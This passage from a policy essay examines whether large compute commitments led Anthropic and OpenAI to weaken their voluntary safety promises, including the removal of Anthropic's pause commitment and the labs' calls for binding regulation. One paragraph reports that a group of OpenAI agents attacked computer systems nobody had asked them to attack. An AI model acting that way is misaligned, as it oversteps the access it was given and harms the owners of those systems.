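AT&T's 1956 settlement probably meets this standard, because AT&T kept its equipment monopoly after drafting the Defense Secretary's letter opposing the antitrust suit. New York's governor softened the RAISE Act, which comes close, though companies seem to have won that change through ordinary lobbying.

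Two other cases don't show that industry action changed safety policy. Nobody has shown that a company threatened to leave Britain to stop the country's AI bill, and the Republican Party had promised to repeal President Biden's AI order before Stargate existed.

The public interest is also harder to define for AI than for telephones. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely could argue that the governor improved the RAISE Act. Carpenter and Moss's standard can't settle that disagreement, but both sides must state their assumptions about the risk to apply it.

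### What researchers know about capture in AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande, 2024), an early study of the subject, drew on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that pursued some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information.

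These interviews are good evidence of how capture might work, but they don't show that it has changed any particular rule. They also took place before Stargate, so they provide little evidence about data centers as a source of influence.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three features of the AI industry that make regulatory capture more likely: rapid innovation, a few companies with most of the resources, and regulators who know much less than the companies do. Officials who know they lack expertise ask experts for advice, and most of those experts work for companies with an interest in the answer. Testing agreements and classified contracts could reduce this problem by teaching officials about the models, or make it worse if officials learn everything from one supplier.

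*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and many others whose income AI threatens could put pressure on a central AI regulator. The regulator might then be strict about AI in law offices and do little about models that can help make weapons. Safety policy would be weak in that case too, but not because of the labs.

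Comparing rules with the public comments on them is a better way to measure influence than asking experts. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason and Susan Webb Yackee, did this for about 30 federal rules and nearly 1,700 comments. It found that agencies tended to change their rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, but did not do the same for other commenters. Researchers can't yet do this for federal rules on frontier models, because the federal government has written almost no binding ones.

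### What Anthropic owes for compute

A lab that needs the construction itself may soften its position without any pressure from officials. In the fall of 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments. It expected to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) reported that the commitments run to 2045, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026.

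Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was just under $17 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate. If sales stayed at that level, the next year's payments would slightly exceed revenue. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is subject to conditions or rights to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The company had $131 billion on hand before it listed its shares, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). That would cover almost two years of payments at the coming year's rate, so Anthropic could afford a pause of several months.

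Lenders also have a stake in the commitments. In June 2026 a group including the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone and the chipmaker Broadcom began raising about $35 billion to give Anthropic more than a gigawatt of compute. A separate company buys the chips with borrowed money and leases the capacity to Anthropic, so the lenders depend on Anthropic's payments. Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) argued that with such long-term financing, each new order makes it harder for the whole industry to slow down. Epoch AI, a research group, has identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with Anthropic's construction.

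Anthropic designed its corporate structure to resist pressure from shareholders, not creditors. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh investors' profits against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Neither the trust nor the founders can cancel the company's lease payments by voting.

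### A call to slow down, and a plan to speed up

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) in September, weeks before the disclosure. He wrote that the industry must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and alarmed that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

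He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab with access much like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone and will accept further limits only if they cover the whole industry.

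Mowshowitz also read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Yet Amodei wants a law against full recursive self-improvement, in which a model improves itself without human involvement. The plan is compatible with such a law as long as people stay involved in the research, but a company whose business depends on automating research has a strong interest in how much human involvement the law requires.

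The table sets Anthropic's spending beside its safety position.

| Date | Compute | Safety position |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Announces $50 billion of American data centers | Promises not to train models without adequate safeguards |
| February 2026 | | Drops its promise to pause |
| April 2026 | Commits over $100 billion to Amazon over ten years | Limits access to Mythos |
| June 2026 | Investors seek $35 billion for its next gigawatt | Asks for government power to block dangerous models |
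| September 2026 | | Calls for the industry to slow down |
| November 2026 | Discloses $895 billion in commitments | Delays its next model and asks for government power over training |

As its compute spending commitments grew, Anthropic weakened its unilateral safety promises and called for stronger legal requirements on all labs. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals while still owing the same payments. If every lab has to slow down, each still pays for compute it can't fully use but probably keeps its customers. Large spending commitments therefore give a lab a reason to avoid unilateral promises and a weaker reason to oppose common rules.

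### The pause that Anthropic removed

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments about dangerous models, since September 2023. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic defined levels of model capability and the protections each required, and committed to pause development if it couldn't provide them.

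Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the pause. Anthropic now lists the steps it will take regardless of what other companies do, and separately the steps it thinks the whole industry should take. It publishes safety goals it calls nonbinding, issues a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and has outsiders review those reports in some circumstances.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

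- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that newer models were out before they ended.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, and Washington was putting competitiveness and growth first.
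- One company could not provide some of the protections alone. The research organization RAND calls the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible" and expects it to need help from national-security agencies.

Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

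None of these reasons involves data centers, though a company would be unlikely to give that reason publicly. Anthropic announced its $50 billion plan three months before the change and made its much larger deal with Amazon two months after it, as Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported. These dates are consistent with Anthropic dropping the pause to protect its construction plans, but they fit equally well with the simpler explanation that fear of falling behind led it both to drop the pause and to buy more compute.

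The dates fit poorly with the idea that Anthropic was trying to please the government. The new policy took effect on the day Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Amodei an ultimatum, and Amodei rejected it two days later.

The political climate best supports the critics' argument. Officials who wanted growth showed little interest in safety rules, which helped persuade Anthropic to drop a promise it had hoped would become law. If the desire for data centers contributed to that lack of interest, it indirectly weakened Anthropic's position, even though nobody had bargained over it.

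Some people outside Anthropic had taken the pause for a firm promise. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Anthropic could still rewrite it because nobody outside the company had the power to enforce it.

In November 2026 Anthropic voluntarily delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. If Anthropic's contractual payments were spread evenly over the year, about $8 billion would fall due in six weeks. Most of that money isn't wasted, since the same chips can serve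 customers and run experiments. The delay shows that a lab with large commitments can still pause, but Anthropic alone made the decision and could decide differently next time.

### OpenAI's commitments and its safety framework

OpenAI's obligations were even larger, relative to its size, than Anthropic's. In November 2025 Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected annualized revenue of just over $20 billion by year-end. The $1.4 trillion figure came from a social media post, not a securities filing, and OpenAI has since paused at least one project, Stargate UK.

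OpenAI had loosened its own safety policy that April, three months after the Stargate announcement. Its updated Preparedness Framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do so only after confirming that the risks had changed, and that it would announce the decision and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. Like Anthropic, it gave competition as the reason.

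The link between government sales and weaker limits is clearer for military work. Until January 2024 OpenAI prohibited all military uses of its models. It then replaced that ban with narrower ones, such as a ban on developing weapons, and explained that it was already working on cybersecurity with the Pentagon's research agency. Google and Anthropic later gave up some of their limits on military work. In these cases the customer wanted the limits removed, a much more direct influence than any that data centers may have had.

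These limits covered what customers could do with a model. Loosening them doesn't by itself make a lab less willing to accept testing or incident reporting. In March 2025, OpenAI was already selling to the armed forces and offered only voluntary testing. By November 2026, it was selling them much more and asking for mandatory safeguards.

### Have promises taken the place of laws?

If voluntary commitments were replacing legislation, politicians would cite them as a reason not to legislate. Bills would lose support only after the companies made their promises. The companies might also weaken the promises once the threat of a law had passed.

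The first sign is that Vice President Vance presented cooperation with companies as preferable to regulation when Trump and the labs signed their accord in September 2026. VandeHei and Allen described the result as a national structure of self-government, in which companies were also deciding how to share their wealth. Anthropic pledged 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund, and Elon Musk promised a share of SpaceX to every American child. Governments normally make such choices through taxes and public spending.

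In September 2026, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a call by lawmakers for all frontier labs to agree on a framework for slowing development that outsiders could verify. The lawmakers asked for a voluntary agreement because they expected AI to advance faster than they could pass laws, but they said they did not see it as a replacement for government action.

Senate talks on the bill that would have let the government block unsafe models had stalled before the accord, which also counts against the theory. A stronger test will come in 2027, when legislators who oppose a new bill can cite four layers of control that the labs already accept.

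Anthropic's promises have partly become law. The company says that the laws in California and New York and the European code of practice drew on the principles behind policies like its own. But legislators copied the duty to publish a safety plan and left out the commitment to pause. California requires a large developer to follow its published plan, though the developer can change the plan if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A lab could therefore remove a commitment to pause from its plan without breaking the law.

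Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge made a broader version of this criticism in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), arguing that companies' safety practices, such as evaluations of their own models, can steer regulators toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. Their argument fits the accord, under which each company chooses its own auditor, but it fits California's law less well because the state can fine a company that breaks it.

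### Limits and requests that cost the labs something

The best reply to the argument that the trade dilutes safety positions is that Anthropic has accepted large losses to keep some of its limits, including losing its Pentagon work over two of them. Its prospectus warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic also kept Claude Mythos from general release in April 2026, when the company was reportedly preparing to go public (Nolan, 2026, *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*). Nolan thought that decision could benefit Anthropic in the long run, so it may not have been a sacrifice.

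Labs have also begun to ask for binding rules. In June, Amodei said that existing transparency laws were not enough. He wanted regulators to test frontier models as they test cars, airplanes and drugs, and to block or reverse the release of unsafe ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, he outlined a federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists what it would do:

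1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, and also training or use inside the company.
3. Evaluators would work inside every frontier lab.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps by making a company wait before using a much more capable model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own.
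5. The law would also moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

A lab worried mainly about its leases would be unlikely to ask for a government power to stop its own training runs. Lotz reported that Amodei also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. OpenAI wanted the opposite in 2025.

Labs risk little by asking for regulation when nobody expects Congress to pass it. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but one scholar told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed. Amodei's request is more convincing than most because he had already made much of it in June, five months before the election. He had also written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

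OpenAI's request is harder to judge. In June 2026 it said that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and safeguards, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The company published a framework that included severe-risk evaluations, public reports and a stronger federal testing center. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that these were not really separate duties, since some can't work until the government builds what they depend on. A company could sincerely support such rules and still face none of them for years.

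### The charge that safety rules favor the biggest labs

Some critics think the labs want strict rules because smaller rivals would struggle to comply. This is capture in Stigler's original sense, where an industry uses regulation to keep competitors out. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller company that sells AI models to businesses, said Amodei's September essay looked like a disguised anti-competitive scheme. He thought it would let "market-dominant" labs write the safety standards, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Gomez also has a commercial interest, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

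The charge is strongest for rules with a fixed cost. Suppose, for illustration, that testing and audits cost every developer $20 million a year. That would be 0.03 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $40 million. California tries to avoid this with a revenue threshold of $500 million, above which the same cost would be at most 4 percent of revenue. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such thresholds spare them. A large customer might, for example, demand the same audits from every supplier.

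The charge is weaker for a speed limit, because making a company wait before it uses its best model in research mostly slows the leaders and gives followers time to catch up. Mills reports the opposite view, that slowing development would hurt smaller challengers most because they rely on quick improvements to compete with companies that have secured chips for years ahead. That would be true of a limit that applied equally to everyone, but probably not of one that applied only to frontier models.

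*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* gives a more general reason for doubt. Technology companies have rarely lobbied for new rules to keep competitors out in recent decades, though they have often used existing regulation to their advantage. The cost of compute already keeps many competitors out, since few start-ups can afford enough chips to train a frontier model, whatever the safety rules are. A lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in compute contracts has less need for a regulatory barrier than a company without them.

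Rules that the labs write together deserve more suspicion. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are reportedly planning a standards body, and Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies can discuss safety. A bill from Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Adam Schiff would create a limited exemption for sharing information about threats, and its sponsors say price-fixing would remain banned. Competitors can have good reasons to discuss a dangerous model, but they could also use those talks to agree on standards that only they can meet.

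Amodei's proposed law is less open to this abuse because government agencies would do the testing or license the organizations that do it. Small developers would be better protected if the law also gave them and publishers of open models a say in the standards.
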